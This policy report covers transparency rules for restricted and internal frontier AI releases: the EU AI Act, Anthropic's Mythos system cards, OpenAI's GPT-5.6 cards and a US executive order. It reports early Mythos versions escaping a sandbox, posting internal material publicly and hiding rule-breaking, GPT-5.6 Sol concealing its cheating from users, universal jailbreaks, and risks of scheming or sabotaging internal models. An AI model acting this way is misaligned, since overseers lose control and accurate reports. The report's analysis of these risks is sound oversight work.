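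Amendments that took effect in July postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, but developers' duties for general-purpose models already apply, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The AI Office soon used its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the requests were the first use of the new powers.

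The Commission sent one set of questions, about safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, to some developers of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data, which is the only document about how a model was made that the Act requires every developer to publish. Mondaq mentions no question about whether companies had published summaries of their Model Reports. The Commission did not name the recipients, and a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law.

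In September, after the attack on Hugging Face, a journalist asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents. He replied that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

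The AI Office may struggle to check many Model Reports closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement. The full reports are confidential, so outside researchers cannot check them instead. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. Through these, it could at least learn of a restricted release that a developer had not reported.

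## Claude Mythos Preview: a full system card for a restricted release

On 7 April 2026, when only about fifty organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a 245-page system card for it. This was the first card Anthropic had published for a model it was not offering to customers generally. A year earlier, Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available before publishing a card for it. Some of Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when its card came out. It is unclear whether any rule required Anthropic to publish the card, or to publish it sooner.

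### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, mainly because it was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Such a model can help defenders repair software, but it can also help attackers break in. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

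The eleven launch partners included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic limited them to cybersecurity work and offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

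Anthropic gave the partners a model with fewer restrictions than it plans for public models with strong cyber abilities. It monitored their use for signs of misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because blocking would have hindered legitimate security work. It also urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could do hard-to-reverse damage. The partners therefore needed safety information more than ordinary customers would have.

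On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the original fifty or so. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

### Six weeks from first use to publication

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model widely on 24 February, 42 days before the card appeared. With earlier models, Anthropic had allowed internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. This time it was worried about what the model might do inside its own systems, so it held a 24-hour review first. A small team ran about a dozen kinds of test, which included replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of consistent hidden goals, and research leaders approved internal use.

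The review missed the most worrying behaviour. In the following weeks Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it also stopped similar evaluations that other people were running. In another incident, it posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions during internal testing, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from an isolated computer and contact the researcher. The model escaped and sent the researcher an unexpected email. It then posted details of the escape on obscure public websites without being asked.

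Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff. It blamed the short time limit, the small group of testers, and tools that could not reproduce the long working sessions in which the problems arose. It had also shared early versions with some outside pilot users, who reported no serious incidents of this kind.

For the first 30 days, the public knew nothing about any of this. The most capable model in Anthropic's February Risk Report was Claude Opus 4.6. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had mistakenly left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store, among nearly 3,000 unpublished files. The draft named the model and described it as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. A spokesperson confirmed that "early access customers"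 were trying it. For the next twelve days, outsiders had the company's alarming description of the model but no test results.

### What the card reports

Although the release was small, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview to the standard it uses for a full public release. The card covers the model's general abilities, hacking, chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misaligned behaviour, resistance to hidden instructions, and the model's possible welfare. An appendix reports how the model handles conversations about suicide and eating disorders, and whether it is politically biased. Anthropic considered these tests less relevant to a release limited to a few security partners, but published the results.

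The model made one attempt at each of 1,507 tasks, which required it to find known flaws in real software from a general description. It scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Outside testers found that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. That network had no active defenders, and the model failed a different simulation based on industrial equipment.

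To test whether Mythos Preview could help with biological weapons, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience to plan a difficult laboratory procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. The groups were small, with twelve people using Mythos Preview and ten using Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete plan.

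The results on AI research were harder to interpret. Anthropic combined scores from many benchmarks into one measure of capability and compared its recent progress with its earlier progress:

slope ratio = recent rate of improvement ÷ earlier rate of improvement

The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. A ratio above 2 could mean that Anthropic had reached its threshold for automated research, but only if AI had caused the acceleration. Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Because research also depends on computing power, Anthropic calculated that this gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double overall progress. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

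Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people who had made the research advances. It was also the evidence Anthropic could support least in public, because it withheld the details as "research-sensitive", though it told outside reviewers more. Readers of the card therefore have to take an important part of the argument on trust.

Anthropic also redacted parts of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate risk report of about 60 pages, to prevent misuse or protect commercial information. It promised to show the full text to some outside reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. The report rated the risk from misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models".

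For many unpatched security flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details of the flaw. The hash doesn't help attackers, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recalculate it and confirm that they match what the company had in April.

Anthropic said it published the card to document and learn about the model while it developed its next general-use models and their safeguards. It did not argue in the introduction that the partners or the public were entitled to the results.

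### Whether Anthropic had to publish

If Mythos Preview exceeded SB 53's computing threshold, a report was due by the day the first partner received the model for its own security work. If the early access was mainly for evaluation, no report was due until Anthropic let partners use the model for their own security work.

Anthropic does not appear to have said whether the law required the card, or how much computing power it used to train Mythos Preview. The company says most Claude models released in 2026 were below the threshold, so the law may not have applied to this one. Although the card includes tests for the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic presented publication as its own choice.

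The evidence conflicts on whether the early access was for evaluation. A spokesperson told Nolan that the customers were there "to test the model", which fits the exception for evaluation. The leaked draft described the purpose as giving organisations a head start in protecting their software. At the launch, Anthropic said that many partners had "already been using" the model for several weeks. If the model exceeded the threshold and those partners were mainly defending their own systems, the card was several weeks late. Outsiders can't tell without the contracts and the training figure.

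A similar dispute concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy's rule on analysing "publicly" deployed models, a rule Anthropic cited in the card. The online essay *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argued that if a release to some fifty organisations was public, so was the earlier release to the launch partners, whose software reaches most of the internet. One reader replied that "public" naturally means open to the public and that Anthropic might have copied the paragraph from an earlier card. Another was tired of hearing that Anthropic had technically promised less than people thought.

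The reader's defence would clear Anthropic of publishing late under this rule, but only by implying that the rule didn't apply to Mythos Preview at all. Anthropic treated the rule as relevant, so the essay has the better argument. The policy's 30-day deadline for internal models might also have applied. If Anthropic had found on 24 February that the model posed significant extra risk, the analysis would have been due in late March. But Anthropic may have made that finding later or not at all, and the essay treats this part of the case as unclear.

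### Advertising or warning

Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the model's danger to promote it. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Mythos model sparks debate over AI safety hype vs. genuine risk*, an automated summary of an online essay, reports their argument that smaller models could find security flaws too. Anthropic did have a commercial interest. The files leaked in March included plans for a retreat at an English manor where the heads of European companies would try unreleased Claude features.

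After finding a flaw, an attacker must still turn it into a working attack. In earlier work on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 had done this only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do it reliably. The results suggest a real jump in ability, but they do not prove that the model could defeat a fully protected browser, because the test left out some of the browser's defences and most of the successes depended on the same two flaws.

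The card also includes much that an advertiser would have left out. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* is an unflattering report, based on the card, about concealment and the model's suspicion that it was being tested. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz thought it safe to assume that the company's account was legitimate.

Even an honest card is hard to check, because people without access cannot repeat the tests. According to a summary of the risk report by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected consistent misalignment in the model. Some of Anthropic's own findings weaken that argument. The 24-hour review had missed the worst behaviour, and in about 29 per cent of the main behavioural tests the model privately considered that it might be in a test, which could have led it to behave better. Anthropic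 thought the rate was low enough to trust the overall picture, given its other evidence.

METR and the research group Epoch AI examined the model before release, and outside groups, including government organisations, tested it for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. This only partly answers the critics, because Anthropic provided the access and summarised many of the findings itself. The day after publication, it corrected its summary of a welfare study by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of that group's report. Two days later, it clarified in the risk report that its staff had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system. Publication at least lets outside testers see how a developer has described their work.

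There was also a case for warning people who could not use the model. In the card, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, objected that people can choose not to climb a mountain, and thought the public was more like passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine. Organisations outside Project Glasswing cannot control whether attackers will one day have a similar model, but after reading the card they could install security updates faster. Regulators without access could learn what to ask about.

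### One card for Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's later Mythos models each have a public counterpart called Fable, and each pair shares one system card. The first pair, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, came out on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. Partners in Project Glasswing received Mythos 5 without the relevant safeguards, but a US export order later interrupted access.

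In the shared card, Anthropic states whether it ran each test on Mythos, to measure what the underlying model can do, or on Fable, to measure what the public will get. On tests such as developing cyberattacks, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, an older public model. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards pass such requests to that model. A reader who confused Mythos with Fable could therefore badly misjudge the danger. Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected charts in three sections that were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable".

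The shared card also gives the public information about the version it cannot use. For instance, it includes Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with biological or chemical weapons, which a card about Fable alone could have left out. Because the card covers both versions, Anthropic avoids a dispute over whether a version with fewer safeguards is "substantially modified" and needs its own report under SB 53.

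Anthropic did the same for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. In that card, Anthropic kept the "low" rating for misalignment risk from its August Risk Report, citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also has a joint card. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page confirms that the two are the same underlying model. Life scientists as well as security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2, at about a third of Mythos Preview's price.

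Anthropic would normally have published a card for each of these pairs at launch even without the restricted version, because each pair includes a public model. Mythos Preview had no public counterpart, so it is the only Mythos release for which Anthropic published a full card solely for a restricted model.

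## OpenAI's restricted releases and the US government's early look

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, the day it gave its first partners access. By contrast, some of Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before its card came out. US government officials had seen the GPT-5.6 models' abilities before the launch, and they knew who OpenAI's partners were. OpenAI did not name the partners publicly, according to TechCentral.

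OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and said in its announcement that it planned to make the models generally available within weeks. As OpenAI described it, the request was about who could use the models and included nothing about a public model card. But if the models exceeded the computing threshold in SB 53, that California law required a report on the day of the limited release.

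### Two system cards in thirteen days

The June card covers the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. OpenAI rated all three "High" for both cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and included some unflattering results in the card. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things the user had not asked for, though still rarely. METR found that Sol cheated unusually often on its software tasks, so it did not trust its estimate of how long a task Sol could complete. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, found that Sol mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. That could mean Sol was less aware of the tests or that its awareness was harder to see.

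People without access could read all this on the first day. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, called the card "the best hint" about the model while he waited for the general release. He also found it a light read that lacked much of what Anthropic puts in its cards.

OpenAI had promised an updated system card when the models became generally available. It published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, when it released the models to the public.

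| | Card of 26 June | Card of 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for | The preview period | General availability |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of the model's behaviour | No section | Two sections |
| Outsiders' attempts to break the safeguards | Mentioned briefly | Sections on four private organisations and the UK institute |
| Dangerous cyber material that the monitors caught in tests | 81.6 per cent | 80.6 per cent |

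The most important addition concerned jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to help with requests it should refuse. For the June card, OpenAI had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of forbidden request. With blocking switched off, the best one let Sol complete 83.0 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI's initial safeguards cut that to 10.0 per cent, and further fixes cut it to zero. In July, OpenAI added that the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of the institute's testing, often within hours. OpenAI had worked to fix those the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

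OpenAI did not say when the institute ran its tests, so it is unclear whether OpenAI knew about these jailbreaks in June. The four private organisations started testing on 3 June and continued for more than a month, so some outside testing was still going on when the partners got access.

The institute also gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets, to see what it would do when it had a reason to cheat. Sol often played down or omitted its cheating in messages to the user, while calling it cheating in its private reasoning. This finding would have been useful to partners checking Sol's work by reading its summaries.

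OpenAI narrowed one of its claims between the two cards. In June, it defended broad access to cyber capabilities by saying that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In the July version of that passage, it said only that they were better at this than at "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The narrower claim does not cover attacks on poorly defended targets or attacks in which a person helps. OpenAI kept the broader claim in the July card's introduction.

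OpenAI updated the card again on 3 August, after the public release, to add tests with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find ways of overriding other models' instructions. SB 53 probably did not require any of the later additions, since OpenAI was only widening access. The June card gave the partners and the public a good deal of early warning, but anyone who read only that version would have thought the safeguards were stronger than they were.

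### What the executive order asks for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, 24 days before the GPT-5.6 preview. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials, using a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. The definition does not include computing power or skill in biology, so a model that could help someone make a virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

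Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The order doesn't limit how long the developer may then restrict the model to them. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer the government only a week. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

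The order does not require anyone to publish anything about a model. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and confidentiality and nondisclosure rules govern its access to a model. Those rules protect trade secrets, and nothing in the order stops a developer from publishing its own model card. But a developer could comply fully without telling the public anything. For example, the NSA might spend a month assessing how well a model breaks into industrial control systems, and the partners might then learn the results, but a water company outside the group would learn them only if the developer chose to publish them or another law required it to.

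Even when a developer publishes, a government agency with early access can learn more by running its own tests. In both GPT-5.6 cards, OpenAI describes its safeguards by summarising an internal report, leaving out details that might help attackers. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders must rely on OpenAI's judgement of what the full report shows.

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 five weeks before the agencies' 1 August deadline for finishing the framework. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration completed the framework in early August but declined to make it public.

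### The order that shut down Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

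The department acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic replied that other available models could already perform the same tasks, and that defenders did so routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

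The department's order was a private letter that required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign person could use the models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. A second letter restored access for some trusted partners on 26 June, the same day as OpenAI's restricted release.

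Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

Anthropic had published a card for both models at launch, so people could read the company's test results, but they could not read the government's reasons for overriding its decision to release. The card did not prevent the order because the dispute was about a weakness that outsiders found after the launch.

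### Whether this amounts to licensing

The executive order expressly does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal website Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) argues that the administration has created a licensing system in practice. The framework was still secret, so it was unclear which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

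The uncertainty about foreign governments affects what the public can learn. The most worrying findings in the July model card for GPT-5.6 came from a British government institute. If the framework kept such institutes from testing a model, the developer would have less independent evidence to publish.

Think tanks on the left and right say the framework is not really voluntary. The liberal Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, describes the arrangement as involuntary preapproval.

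The argument is convincing about the government's power. Officials had shut down a rival's best models two weeks before they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and by then had only begun to let them back. OpenAI could have refused, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it did. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says more generally that labs probably comply because resisting would be worse for them.

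"Licensing" is a less accurate description of how the process works. Under a normal licensing system, applicants know what they must show, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, makes a similar distinction between a governance process, which has published thresholds and time limits, and official discretion, which depends on relationships and often on politics. In June, the companies faced something closer to discretion, which a developer may find harder to plan for than a licence.

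OpenAI accepted the GPT-5.6 restriction as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. It argued that this degree of government control should not become permanent, because it would keep good tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. Sam Altman, its chief executive, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI also argued in the card that defenders had limited time to repair their systems before AI became better at attacking them, which implies that each week of restricted access harms security.

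There is still a good case for the government's early look. Models skilled at hacking have both civilian and military uses, and De Mooy notes that governments have for decades reviewed such technologies before release. An intelligence agency may know which systems an enemy is likely to attack, but a developer usually does not. The UK institute broke GPT-5.6's safeguards, which also suggests that a few more weeks of outside testing can find serious problems.

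That case supports a delay for testing. It gives much weaker support for letting officials help choose a company's customers, and hardly any for keeping the criteria secret. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption long used public thresholds, such as key length in bits, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The government could do the same for AI by publishing the level of cyber capability that triggers a review. The Atlantic Council's article calls for legislation, because a later president could easily undo an executive measure.

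### GPT-Rosalind-6 and its addendum

OpenAI also restricts models on its own initiative. In April 2026, it launched GPT-Rosalind, a series for biology and drug discovery, with customers including Amgen and Moderna. According to a note dated 11 September in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the series had left "research preview" and was available worldwide to eligible organisations. A rule that applied only to previews would therefore have stopped covering the series in September, even though the public still could not use it.

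On 30 October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 and published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which supplements the card of an existing model, GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains that the two models have the same weights and that OpenAI did no further training for the new version. The models differ in which questions they will answer and who may ask them.

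The new tests are mostly about biology. Three compare the model's usefulness to scientists with that of the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Scores rose from 28.9 to 49.6 per cent in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7 to 37.7 per cent in genomics, and from 44.0 to 61.3 per cent on tasks that working scientists supplied. OpenAI ran the genomics test on a different set-up from the one customers use, so customers may get different results.

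Eight more tests cover biological and chemical risk. One of them measures knowledge that could help someone cause harm. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent of the questions in that test, compared with 29.2 per cent for Astra and 1.8 per cent for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Scored on its most common answer from 32 attempts, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3 per cent right, while Astra got 63.3 per cent. Because the two models have the same weights, the gap presumably reflects Astra's refusals more than any lack of knowledge.

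A model that refuses can look less capable than it is, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate what the model might do if someone got past its safety training. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0 per cent on this measure, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability. It passed the corresponding threshold on three of four such tests, and OpenAI kept the "High" rating for biological and chemical risk. According to OpenAI, the model still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

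OpenAI gave the model the same "Critical" rating for cybersecurity as Astra. The addendum has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but its table of contents shows no separate tests under either, compared with eight under biology. Reusing Astra's results is reasonable when the weights are identical, since lower barriers to biology questions should not make a model better at hacking.

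Leaving out results from outside biology was a little riskier with the previous version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), that model was GPT-5.5 with further training, and OpenAI omitted the results because it considered the two models comparable outside biology. Further training can change how a model behaves in other areas, so readers had to trust OpenAI that this had not happened.

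An addendum also depends on the accuracy of the original card. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI lowered one of Astra's biology scores from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent. Astra had been able to search the web during that test, but the models it was compared with had not.

To get access, an organisation must show that it has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model and adequate control over who uses it. OpenAI also verifies the identity of private organisations. Government bodies apply separately and may use the model only for approved work on biosecurity, biodefence and preparing for health emergencies. Customers must have a qualified person review the model's output before they base an experiment, a publication or an important decision on it. API access needs separate approval. OpenAI did not widen eligibility for the new version.

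Under SB 53, OpenAI could have argued that a model with unchanged weights was not "substantially modified" and needed no new report, but it published the addendum anyway. The addendum lets outsiders see how much more the approved laboratories can get from the model than ordinary Astra users can, which was impossible to work out from Astra's card.

OpenAI has been less consistent with its cybersecurity models, since it released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted users before publishing the model's card. The later GPT-6 Cyber has its own card, although it too is a version of Astra. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained it specifically for authorised research into security flaws and taught it to stay within the targets a researcher is allowed to attack. OpenAI also built a new safety test for it, based in part on the July attack on Hugging Face. Because training had changed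 the model's behaviour, Astra's results could not show whether GPT-6 Cyber would respect those limits.

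## Models used only inside the company

GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos Preview had some outside users. SB 53 requires no public report on a model that only the developer's own staff and systems use, no matter how capable the model is or how long the company uses it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic had no plans to release its "Model 2".

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, gave an early and detailed account of the dangers of models used only inside the company. They expected developers to keep their best models internal for longer, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more in-house than on sale, and selling it also helps competitors. They had almost no public evidence of what developers let internal models do, and said that parts of their analysis were speculative. Some public evidence has appeared since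 then.

### How an unreleased model can do harm

Someone could steal the model. A foreign state or a competitor that copied the weights would have a system that might be better than anything on the market, without the filters that customers face. An intruder could also secretly run jobs on the company's computers without copying the weights. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that strong protection, such as keeping the model off internet-connected networks, costs money and slows work, while competition pushes companies to move quickly.

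Staff could misuse a model kept inside the company. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, including those the public version refuses. An employee might use one to plan a crime, or rewrite the model's standing instructions so that it favours their own interests. An employee could also tamper with the next model's training data to plant a hidden behaviour that survives into later generations. Stix and colleagues also worried that if only a few executives had access to a very powerful model, they could gain economic and political power without anyone outside the company noticing.

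The model itself could act harmfully. Customers usually reach a model through an interface that limits and records what they do. Inside the company, the same model may be able to read confidential code, change it and start training runs. A misaligned model with those permissions could do real damage, especially if it was scheming, which Stix and colleagues define as pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. When they wrote, researchers had seen scheming only in clumsy forms and in controlled tests. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) attributes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an outside company, to unreleased models.

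An internal model also affects the models that come after it. If it writes training code, produces training data or helps run safety tests, its mistakes or deliberate sabotage can carry over to its successor. The successor may then speed up work on the next model, until people can no longer follow how the company builds its systems. This matters to the public even if every released model looks safe, because the company may have relied on a flawed internal model to test them.

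A system card published at release comes too late to warn anyone about these dangers. Stix and colleagues therefore proposed that developers write one before internal use begins. They wanted developers to share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies, but did not call for publishing it. They also proposed two internal bodies, one to run internal deployment day to day and a board to oversee it.

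### What developers must report now

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing. New York's RAISE Act will require similar confidential summaries from January 2027.

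The public will not see California's summaries. The statute, which AGORA reproduces, exempts them from public records requests and requires the office to limit access to staff who need to know. It lets the state pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. The office's annual public report, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised, combined information about safety incidents.

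Other parts of SB 53 make it difficult for a developer to assess nothing and send the state nothing, which the words "any assessment" would allow if read alone. A large developer's published framework must explain how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the review required before the company uses a model "extensively internally". The developer must then follow the framework. The public can therefore read the company's procedure, but the summary of results goes to the state.

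Developers must report some incidents to the state within 15 days, even if the model has never left the company. One kind is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody was hurt. The reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

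Kwon and Casper found three gaps in these rules. First, neither state defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff using a model, the hours it runs or how much the company depends on it. A company might call six months of daily coding work an experiment and claim that extensive use has not begun.

Quarterly summaries may also come weeks after a model has changed. A developer might assess a model in January, then train it on company code and give it new tools throughout February. By March the model could be far more capable, even though no single change met the company's own test for an update. The developer might report the difference in its next quarterly summary, but it would already have been using the changed model for weeks. Mythos Preview went from wide internal use to launch in 42 days, less than half a quarter.

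The last gap is that the state receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify them. It may not even know which companies to ask, because the developers hold the facts that determine whether the law covers them, such as their computing power. New York's register will identify the developers but not their internal models.

Kwon and Casper note that in the EU, the detailed Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office would mainly see the company's general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. But they think most internal models in working use would count as on the market. Their reading of the AI Act is much the same as the one the Commission gave in 2024. If that reading is right, the AI Office should be receiving Model Reports on models that have never been released to the public.

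Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial plans before testing begins. The nuclear comparison is closer because an internal model, like a reactor, mostly endangers outsiders when something goes wrong, whereas drug trials expose outside patients to the product.

### What outsiders could usefully know

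Charnock and colleagues tried to specify what developers should disclose. They define an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's own research or infrastructure. These include AI research, machine-learning engineering, producing training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems.

By this definition, a model can be on sale to everyone and still count as internally deployed. Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, count only models that nobody outside the company can use. The broader definition fits the risks better, because Claude Fable 5.2 with permission to change Anthropic's training code would pose a different risk from Fable 5.2 answering a customer's question, and a system card about the product might include little about the internal use. Charnock and colleagues use the term "unreleased models" only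 for models that outsiders cannot use. These models raise an additional problem because outsiders cannot test them.

They sort the proposed disclosures into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Benefit | Risk | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tasks; share of computing power that internal models use | Shows sudden jumps in ability and the pace of automated research | Reveals strategy to rivals and may make them race | Give regulators details first; publish later or in rounded form |
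| Usage | Tasks; how long models run without human direction | Shows how far a mistake could spread | Reveals working methods; bad publicity | Publish a broad summary; give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | Shows whether safeguards work and helps experts find faults | Helps attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them | Publish a redacted account; send auditors the rest securely |
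| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Shows who is responsible and how great the insider risk is | Exposes weak procedures | Publish a summary; allow confidential outside reviews |

Some information about internal use is already public. OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. Outsiders can learn from this that a model was helping to build its successor, and the disclosure contains little that a competitor could copy.

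The governance risk is harder to remove. If a company has to publish whatever it finds, managers may prefer not to look very hard. Confidential reviews reduce that incentive, but the public then has to rely on the reviewer. Companies might also use a rival's disclosures to argue that their own weak controls are normal.

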